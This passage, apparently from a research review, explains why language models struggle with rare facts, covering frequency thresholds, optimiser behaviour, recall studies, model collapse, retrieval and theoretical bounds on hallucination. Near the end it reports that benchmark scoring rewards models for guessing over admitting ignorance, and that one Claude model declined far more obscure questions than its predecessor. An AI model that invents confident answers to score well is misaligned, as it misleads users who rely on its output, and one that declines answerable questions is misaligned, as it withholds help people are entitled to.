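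To measure how the threshold changes with model size, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law, and mixed them into web text so that they made up 1% of the total. They defined each model's threshold as the frequency of the most common group on which its accuracy fell below 80%. The threshold was proportional to model size to the power −1.152, whereas the theory predicted −1.283, based on the α of 0.283 obtained from the loss on web text. The measured exponent means that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer, compared with the predicted 19 times. The theory correctly predicted that the threshold falls faster than model size grows, but only roughly predicted how much faster.

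The gap may exist partly because the theory describes an ideal model at the end of training and accounts only for each fact's overall frequency. Huang and colleagues' spacing experiments show that the timing of examples also matters. Gu and colleagues found a similar relation in three families of open models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2), but this is weaker support than the controlled experiment because they relied on Wikipedia page views, a poor stand-in for the frequency of rare entities.

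Because of this threshold, removing some facts from the training data can increase the total number a model learns. In one experiment, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of the mixture. Keeping only a random quarter of the biographies, which made each remaining one more frequent, raised accuracy over the full set to 23.5%. Keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%, but at 62.5% each biography was again too rare and accuracy fell back to near zero. The model cannot learn about the people whose biographies are removed, however.

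Shortening the text avoids that sacrifice. Gu and colleagues continued pretraining a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that included real Wikipedia biographies, and added compact lines containing only a name, birth date and occupation. The biographies' total share of the mixture stayed at 10%, but each fact took fewer tokens and so appeared more often. When the compact lines totalled 30% of the original biographies' length, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

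These jumps also make small trial runs unreliable for choosing data. Developers often compare datasets on small models before training a large one. A small model may learn nothing from a dataset that a larger model would learn almost completely, so developers could reject useful text.

### Why gradient descent is slow on rare words

Even a model with enough capacity may take a very long time to learn a rare item. The time depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into changes to the weights. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Because the gradient is averaged over the data, a rare word contributes little to it.

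Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a simplified model in which each word has its own weight. After t steps, the remaining error for word k is

(1 − ηπ_k)^t × initial error

where π_k is the word's frequency and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. A higher learning rate would speed up the rare words, but above about 1/π₁, where π₁ is the frequency of the most common word, training becomes unstable. At that limit, under Zipf's law, the error for the word of rank k shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/k at each step. The most common word needs one step. The hundredth needs 69 steps to halve its error, and the ten-thousandth needs about 6,900.

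Adam, for years the usual optimiser for language models, divides the change to each weight by a running average of the recent size of that weight's gradient. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. In the example, the gradient is proportional to the word's frequency. Both rules cancel this effect, so rare and common words make equally fast progress, at least early in training. Later, sign descent with a fixed step size overshoots and oscillates around the solution.

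Kunstner and colleagues compared gradient descent with the Adam optimizer on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They sorted tokens by frequency into ten groups that each made up about 10% of the text. Gradient descent hardly reduced the loss on the rarest groups, whereas Adam reduced it in every group. In heavy-tailed data, rare tokens together make up enough of the text that slow progress on them also slows the fall in average loss, whereas slow progress on a single rare category with 1% of the data would hardly affect the average.

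Experiments with images indicate that the imbalance itself is an important cause. On the MNIST handwritten digits, gradient descent and Adam both brought the training loss to zero. Kunstner and colleagues then added about 10,000 new categories with only five images each, so that rare categories made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both. The gap appeared even when the optimiser used the whole dataset at every step, so it does not depend on the randomness of small batches. Kunstner and colleagues don't regard imbalance as the only reason for Adam's advantage. They also mainly studied how well models fit their training data, and a good fit to a few rare examples may not carry over to new ones.

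### When the advantage reverses

Adam-like rules are not better for every skewed distribution. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. They asked how the number of training steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value grows with vocabulary size, d.

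When word frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of exactly 1, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows as d^(1−ε), where d is the vocabulary size and ε is the fraction of excess loss remaining. For sign descent with a well-chosen step size, it grows as d^(1/2). If the goal is to remove 90% of the excess loss (ε = 0.1), quadrupling the vocabulary multiplies the steps by about 3.5 for gradient descent and by 2 for sign descent. If the goal is to remove only 30% (ε = 0.7), gradient descent scales better, with a factor of about 1.5, because a rough fit requires only the common words, which gradient descent learns quickly.

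With an exponent above 1, most of the loss comes from a limited number of common words. The number of steps gradient descent needs then doesn't depend on the vocabulary size, while sign descent still needs more steps as the vocabulary grows. An exponent of 1 is the worst case for gradient descent, because the frequencies differ enormously and the rare words still make up much of the text. The predicted growth matched measurements on real web text, but only for this very simple model. The analysis also leaves out momentum, which Adam uses to average successive updates.

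### Muon and the rarest facts

Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix of weights at once. It splits the matrix's gradient into perpendicular components and makes them equal in size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that this suits the parts of a model that store facts. If a matrix stores each fact as a link between a direction for the subject and a direction for the answer, then common facts produce the large components of the gradient and rare facts the small ones. Muon therefore lets rare facts affect the update about as much as common ones. Adam adjusts each weight separately, and since one weight can help to store many facts, common facts may still dominate its updates.

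To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about invented people. The number of training examples per person ranged from 196,608 for the most common to 6 for the rarest. This was the share of answers with a correct first token after 10,000 steps:

| Training examples per person | Muon | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
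| 96 | 100% | 100% | 42.2% |
| 24 | 100% | 89.0% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 97.6% | 26.4% | 12.6% |

Muon leads partly because it learns faster. For people with 96 examples, accuracy with Adam rose from 31% after 2,000 steps to 100% after 10,000, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap for the rarest people too. The proposed mechanism has better support. When Wang and colleagues used Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the parts of attention that pass information on, where other work locates stored facts, accuracy for the rarest people was 95.4%. When they used it only for the parts of attention that select which earlier tokens to use, accuracy was 28.6%. They also proved that Muon learns common and rare facts almost equally well in a one-layer model, assuming that different facts have perpendicular representations.

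A better optimiser makes rare items quicker to learn, but it does not remove the competition for capacity. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with 32 tasks, narrow networks trained with Adam still dropped the rare tasks. If a fact is below the threshold frequency for a model's size, the best-supported remedies are using a larger model or giving the fact a larger share of the training data.

### Where Adam settles

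Training that makes fast early progress can still end at the wrong result. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam-like rules can settle on probabilities that are too low for rare tokens. When a rare token appears, it produces a large gradient that should raise its probability. That gradient also enlarges the running average that the optimiser divides by, so the upward step is smaller than it should be. During the long stretch before the token appears again, each batch lowers its probability slightly. These downward steps grow as the running average shrinks, and together they outweigh the upward one.

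The size of the error depends on how long the running average lasts, which a setting called β₂ controls, compared with the gap between a token's appearances. At β₂ = 0.95, the average covers roughly the last 20 batches. For a simplified version of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar calculates that the token's final probability is 77% of the correct value if it appears every 20 batches, 22% if it appears every 100 and 3% if it appears every 200. The learning rate does not affect these figures. When tokens appeared at random intervals instead, the error was larger for the rarer ones.

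In a small language model trained on artificial text, Adam with β₂ = 0.95 typically gave the rarest tokens about 7% of their correct probability. Raising β₂ to 0.999 brought this to about 94%. Plain gradient descent with momentum gave the closest overall fit to the true distribution. Although this method has been found to be slow, the problem was small and the run was long enough to make up for that. Nobody has yet established whether the effect is noticeable in large language models.

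Any such effect should matter most when batches are small. With β₂ = 0.95 and 4 million tokens per batch, as in large pretraining runs, only tokens rarer than about 1 in 80 million appear less than once every 20 batches. With 4,096 tokens per batch, the threshold is about 1 in 80,000, so the effect could extend to a substantial part of the vocabulary during fine-tuning on small batches. Kar's analysis suggests using larger batches or a higher β₂ when batches are small.

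## How often must a fact appear before a model can recall it?

How many times a fact must appear before a model can recall it depends on the model's size and on the fact's share of the training data. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) describes models trained on a database of linked facts. They needed 20 or more passes through the data to bring their rate of false answers close to the minimum for their size, and they gave false answers more often when the set of facts was larger. For models trained on web text, researchers first have to find out how often the text states each fact.

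### Counting relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often facts appear in 2.1 terabytes of training text. They used an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, which they called relevant documents. They read a sample of 300 and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. A count of ten relevant documents may therefore include only about three that give the answer.

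Several families of open models then answered general-knowledge questions. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of them correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Its accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

To test whether frequency causes recall, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Both models did badly on questions that had few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain part of the drop. Because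 they deleted all the relevant documents at once, the experiment shows that the documents matter but not how much each additional one helps.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. In the BLOOM family, accuracy on these questions rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending this line to human accuracy gave an estimate of more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 10¹⁵.) They did not expect more data to help much either. The counts of relevant documents in different collections had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a new collection would mostly repeat facts that were already common.

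### How the forecast has fared

The largest open models now have one to two trillion parameters, and both they and comparable closed models recall many little-known facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models' storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and asked for the answer. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article.

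By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Models of this class failed to recall 26–34% when they answered immediately, and 11–12% when they could first write out their reasoning. Rarity mainly affected recall, not storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning raised recall of the rare facts by 20 points and of the popular ones by 11.

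The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. The article's text may also have helped models guess answers they had not stored.

Recall is much worse further out in the tail. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. They sampled eight answers to each question and labelled a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter were correct. For each model, 67–93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the language. The share of facts known in Arabic rose from 6.5% with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 to 12.9% with the 31-billion version, but 83% remained unknown. Letting the smaller version reason first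 raised its share only to 9.0%.

Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is missing, because none of the eight answers was correct for 91–98% of the unknown facts. But they did not supply the original article text, so some of these facts might pass Calderon and colleagues' storage test. The two studies also used different models and facts, and neither repeats the test behind the 10¹⁸ forecast. Together, they suggest that the forecast was too pessimistic about moderately obscure facts but correct that scaling is slow to help with the rarest ones.

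### A joint law of size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored every reference from 0 to 1 on whether it was real, accurate and relevant. They had no access to the training data, so they used the number of works on a topic in OpenAlex, a public index of research, as a stand-in for frequency. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

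quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula gives these predictions:

| Topic | Works | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Microfinance loan repayment | 1,341 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
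| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was not among the 16 models, so it offers a small test of the formula. The formula predicts 0.91 on climate change, where the model scored 0.90, and 0.56 on rural school dropout, where it scored 0.43. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, though the rounded coefficients above give 33 trillion.

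The S shape fits an explanation based on superposition, in which facts share the same neurons. In this explanation, a fact's signal grows with its frequency, while interference from other facts shrinks as the model grows. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the interference. The references support the role of frequency. Those that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled less-cited papers.

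Model size explains 42% of the variation in scores, and topic explains another 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.32, while the Qwen3 version of the same size scored 0.05.

The coefficients also imply that a tenfold increase in model size offsets a roughly 1,600-fold drop in S. In Gu and colleagues' controlled experiment, a tenfold larger model could learn facts only about 14 times rarer. The two figures measure different things. A topic with more papers has more facts to learn as well as more repetition of each one, and a model asked for any ten references can choose the best known. The formula is therefore useful for comparing topics, but it doesn't show how many times a model must see a particular fact.

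### Inferring size from knowledge

If larger models know more obscure facts, a test of obscure facts should reveal roughly how large a model is. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, built such a test with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from easy general knowledge to the specialities of little-cited computer scientists. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a model can store at most about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

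Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. The trend is this regular partly because Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into levels and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, had nearly 10 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. They also found that 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the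 size of closed models. The revised version of the paper, which no longer penalises wrong answers, estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

The link between size and recall held up under this check. So did the finding that open models of a given size did not get measurably better at recalling obscure facts between 2023 and 2026. Over the same period, their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month. Better training methods have made small models much better at reasoning but have not noticeably increased their knowledge of obscure facts.

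### Frequency or something else?

Most of these studies measure the popularity of a topic or entity, but recall should depend on how often the text states the particular fact. In Li's results, popularity made more difference to questions about names than to questions about founding years. When an entity had articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names and 47% of questions about founding years. For entities with articles in one to five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. Every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name, but few give the year it opened. Similarly, Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer rose with the number of documents that mentioned either entity alone.

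Popularity data can also be wrong. Li examined four researchers listed as highly cited whom models rarely recognised, and three had been credited with citations belonging to someone else with the same name.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder to understand. People who could see the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models given the right paragraph. The answers could still be harder to remember, though, so the retraining experiment and the experiments with invented facts, where researchers set the frequency themselves, are better evidence that frequency matters.

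To test whether unfamiliar wording hinders recall, Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the article with natural rewordings, and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when asked in the order of the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and 74% when asked in reverse (which band played its first gig there?). Reverse questions were no harder with multiple-choice answers, so the models could identify links that they failed to recall.

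### When a common fact displaces a rare one

A model sometimes answers a more common question that resembles the one it was asked. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because "North Korea" outweighed "singer". They call this overshadowing and show that it can occur even when every statement in the training data is true.

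They trained models on artificial pairs of statements that shared most of their tokens but had different answers. One kind of statement was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. They then measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gave that answer to the common prompt. This rate, R, followed

R = α log(P/P₀)

where P is how many times as common the dominant statement is, and α and P₀ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore raises the rate as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The rate also rose with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to the part that distinguishes it. A single distinguishing word in a long prompt is easy to overlook.

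More surprisingly, the rate rose with model size. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same for fine-tuned models. The experiments used small datasets in which nearly identical prompts competed directly, so they may not contradict the finding that larger models recall more rare facts. Larger models may store more rare facts overall but still be more likely to follow a familiar pattern when a rare prompt closely resembles a common one.

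Overshadowing can sometimes be reduced without retraining. Zhang and colleagues hide one part of the prompt at a time, compare the model's predictions with and without it, and boost the answers that depend on the hidden part. This improved results by 13% to 28% on three tests of overshadowing.

### What weakens rare knowledge after pretraining

Post-training can keep a model from stating rare facts it has stored. Badhe and colleagues argue that because preference data favour common topics, reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to hedge or give generic answers about obscure ones. The effect may be large. In Li's comparison of two Claude models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions at the fifth level of obscurity, and its successor, Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Overall accuracy fell from 73% to 51%. The newer model may have known less, but the increase in refusals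 probably explains most of the drop. Fine-tuning can also improve recall. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 0.70 on Smith and colleagues' references, compared with 0.64 for the original.

Popular facts can be more fragile than rare ones when a model is updated. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that, after researchers updated facts in four models, answers about related facts changed from right to wrong more often when they involved well-connected entities than when they involved obscure ones. A popular fact is easier to learn, but it has more links to other facts that an update can disturb.

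Recall also depends on how the system picks tokens. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 90%. Suppose a model gives three wrong names probabilities of 50%, 30% and 12%, and the right one 4%. The three wrong names total 92%, so the system will never produce the right one, however often someone asks. This makes little difference to a single answer, which would be right only 4% of the time without the cutoff. It matters more when a user samples many answers and checks them, or when the outputs become training data.

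Some safeguards have a similar side effect. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) reduce copying of copyrighted text by taking a weighted geometric mean of a large model's predictions and those of a smaller model trained only on openly licensed text. For example, the large model might give the right name a probability of 80% and a common wrong name 10%, while the small model gives them 0.1% and 30%. With equal weights, the wrong name then becomes about six times as likely as the right one. He and colleagues report that overall factual accuracy stayed close to the original, but an overall score can hide losses on facts that only the large model can recall.

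### Training on model-written text

When models learn from text that other models wrote, rare items can disappear. An item that should appear once on average in a random sample has a 37% chance of not appearing. If it is missing and the next model trains only on that sample, neither that model nor any model trained on its output can learn the item. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. They fine-tuned a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before, and quality fell with each generation. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in the training data.

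In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers usually add model-written text to their existing data instead of replacing it. They proved that, in a simple regression model, error grows without limit if each generation's data replace the previous data, but stays below a fixed bound if the data accumulate. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

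Keeping the original data prevents rare facts from vanishing, but they can still become less frequent as model-written text is added. If that text omits a fact and grows to nine times the volume of the original, the fact becomes ten times rarer in the mixture and could fall below the frequency a model needs to recall it.

### Looking facts up

With retrieval, a model doesn't need to have memorized a fact, because a system searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues supplied three Wikipedia paragraphs using BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, and most for rare facts, on which the models no longer did especially badly. Supplying the correct paragraph directly helped even more.

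The search step still worked slightly less well for rare facts. The test also favoured retrieval, because the questions came from a dataset whose answers are in Wikipedia. A search cannot help if no document in the collection contains the fact.

A system also has to decide when to search, and the model's internal state can help it do so. Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from this state, before the model began its answer, whether the model knew a fact. Given one fact the model knew and one it never got right, the classifier ranked the known fact higher in 89% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. They left out facts that a model recalls only some of the time, which would be harder to classify.

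## Why do models make up answers about rare facts?

When a language model lacks a fact, it often gives a plausible wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know". Researchers call this a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because he was born in the autumn.

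False statements in the training text cause some of these errors. But Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model can be unable to avoid them even if all its training text is true.

### The singleton bound

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. In the simplest setting, each training document states one true fact, the documents are independent random draws from some source, and the model writes statements without a prompt. Its hallucination rate is the share of those statements that are false.

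Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 20%. The Good-Turing estimate implies that about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A model that imitates the source closely will also write about such people 20% of the time. It can only guess their birthdays, so it will be right once in 365 tries, and about 19.9% of all its birthday statements will be false.

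The errors in this example are all about people missing from the training text. The model may have memorised every birthday that appears once. Those birthdays matter here only because their number indicates how much is missing from the text.

Kalai and Vempala's general result is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

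Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. The calculation groups statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then replaces each statement's real probability with the average for its group. Miscalibration is the largest difference, over all sets of statements, between the total probability the model gives a set and the set's total under these averages. The term e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones. The last term allows for error in the Good-Turing estimate and shrinks as the number of documents, n, grows. At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) and 100 million documents, it is 0.06 percentage points.

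The third term is negligible for facts about lunches, where the false combinations of person, food, place and time vastly outnumber the true ones. But birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so at 99% confidence the term is 3/(364 × 0.01), or 82 percentage points. At that confidence, this version of the bound guarantees nothing about the birthday example, though a later version fixes this.

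### Why the bound holds

The proof has three steps. First, the missing mass is close to the singleton rate. Second, a calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much probability as they have in reality. Averaging within a group of seen and unseen statements could move some of this probability to the seen ones, but the unseen ones are so numerous that the shift is tiny. Third, the training data doesn't show which unseen statements are true, and almost all of them are false, so almost all the probability the model gives them goes to falsehoods.

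The third step rests on the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Real facts are often more predictable than that. If someone eats the same lunch every day, for example, a model can learn the pattern, and Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as such patterns become more common.

They also show that the lower bound can't be much higher in general. A model could memorise every fact in its training data and write a random unseen statement with a probability equal to the singleton rate. It would be almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate would be no higher than the singleton rate.

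### From writing to recognising

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the result to prompts, to answers of "I don't know" and to errors of any kind. They start from the idea that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are drawn at random from all the plausible false ones. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of false statements. Then

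error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − V/E − miscalibration

where V is the number of valid statements. The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false. Miscalibration is simpler here: it is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The model can make two kinds of mistake on the test. It can accept a false statement, which means it generates that statement with a probability above 1/E, at least twice the statement's share of the test. It can also reject true statements, which means it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/E. A calibrated model must still give the statements at or below this threshold the same total probability as they have in the training distribution. The V valid statements can account for at most V/E of that total,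 so the rest goes to false statements.

Pretraining pushes this kind of miscalibration towards zero. If the gap were not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a single factor, then rescaling the whole distribution to sum to 1, would lower the loss.

For arbitrary facts that the training data lack, no classifier can do better than chance, and this brings back the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99%,

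error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In the birthday example, a perfectly calibrated model must have an error rate of at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With only a million examples, the guarantee drops to 7.7%.

"I don't know" counts as a valid answer in this theory, so a model that always gave it would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly. A calibrated model gives that answer only as often as it follows the same question in the training text. Kalai and Vempala note that writers rarely break off to admit ignorance in ordinary text.

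### Errors outside the bound

The bound does not apply to systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule. It also does not explain errors about facts that appear repeatedly. Most academic papers are listed in several places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why models must invent references. Models still invent them, which Kalai and Vempala suspect is due to limited capacity.

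The experiments on threshold frequency support that suspicion, since small models can fail to learn facts that appear thousands of times in their training data. The bound describes an ideal learner that retains everything in its training data. For a real model, a fact it failed to store is much like one that was never in the data, so its error rate can be far above the singleton rate.

Other errors don't depend on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Some come from weak methods. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The researchers also list unusual prompts, false training text and problems that are too hard to compute, such as breaking a code, as sources of error.

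Even for arbitrary facts, the size of the problem in real training text is uncertain. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of posts about everyday events state something that appears only once, but this figure is an illustration rather than a measurement.

### Changing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts were repeated. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, and trained them on true film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They drew the number of copies of each record from a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, then sampled 10,000 records from all the copies. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which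 is why hallucination could stay below the singleton rate. They used the bound as a guide and did not check the inequality itself.

In this experiment, a heavier tail produced fewer hallucinations. A few records had so many copies that they took up much of the sample, leaving less room for singletons. Knowing that data are heavy-tailed is therefore not enough to predict how often a model will invent facts. The singleton rate also depends on how the probability is divided between common and rare facts and on the size of the sample.

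Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting 312 of the training records (about 6%) twice. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, while the original singleton rate stayed the same. The extra copies made the models overconfident about those records, so the models repeated them more often and produced fewer new combinations.

The results for neural language models were mixed. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older models on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training cut hallucinations by about 40%, but accuracy on direct questions stayed level when it would have kept improving under ordinary training. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chat models, the same late repetition increased hallucinations. Early repetition reduced them by 8–10%, and repeating examples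 both early and late had little or no effect in any model.

Their measure of hallucination may also make the method look more useful than it is. It covers biographies that the model writes freely, so a model can improve its score by repeatedly writing about the same few people. That does not help a user who asks about someone else.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented answer.

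Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. One declines to answer the other 40, and the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the model that guesses scores 64 and the other scores 60. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose including a confidence target, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t.

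| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Earlier tests had also penalised errors, usually without telling the model by how much. If the target is in the question, a single model can do best at every target by adjusting how willing it is to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all prominent rankings still rewarded guessing. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a model that finds nothing still scores better on average by guessing.

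Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argued again in *Nature* that testing models for accuracy encourages them to hallucinate, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper convincingly explains what the tests reward, but it does not show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from those rewards. The jump in refusals from one Claude model to the next in Li's test suggests that developers can train models to decline despite those rewards.

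### Can post-training escape the bound?

Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, so their bound does not rule it out. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this account. However, calibration on multiple-choice questions is not the same as calibration over everything a model might write.

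Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call innovation. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model with any innovation very probably gives some probability to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone cannot prevent this. To avoid it, a model has to move probability from unseen statements to statements it has seen or to "I don't know".

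The model also has to recognise which facts it has learned. Aijaz and colleagues trained classifiers whose results suggest that the model's internal state often contains this information.

### What a model loses by avoiding the unseen

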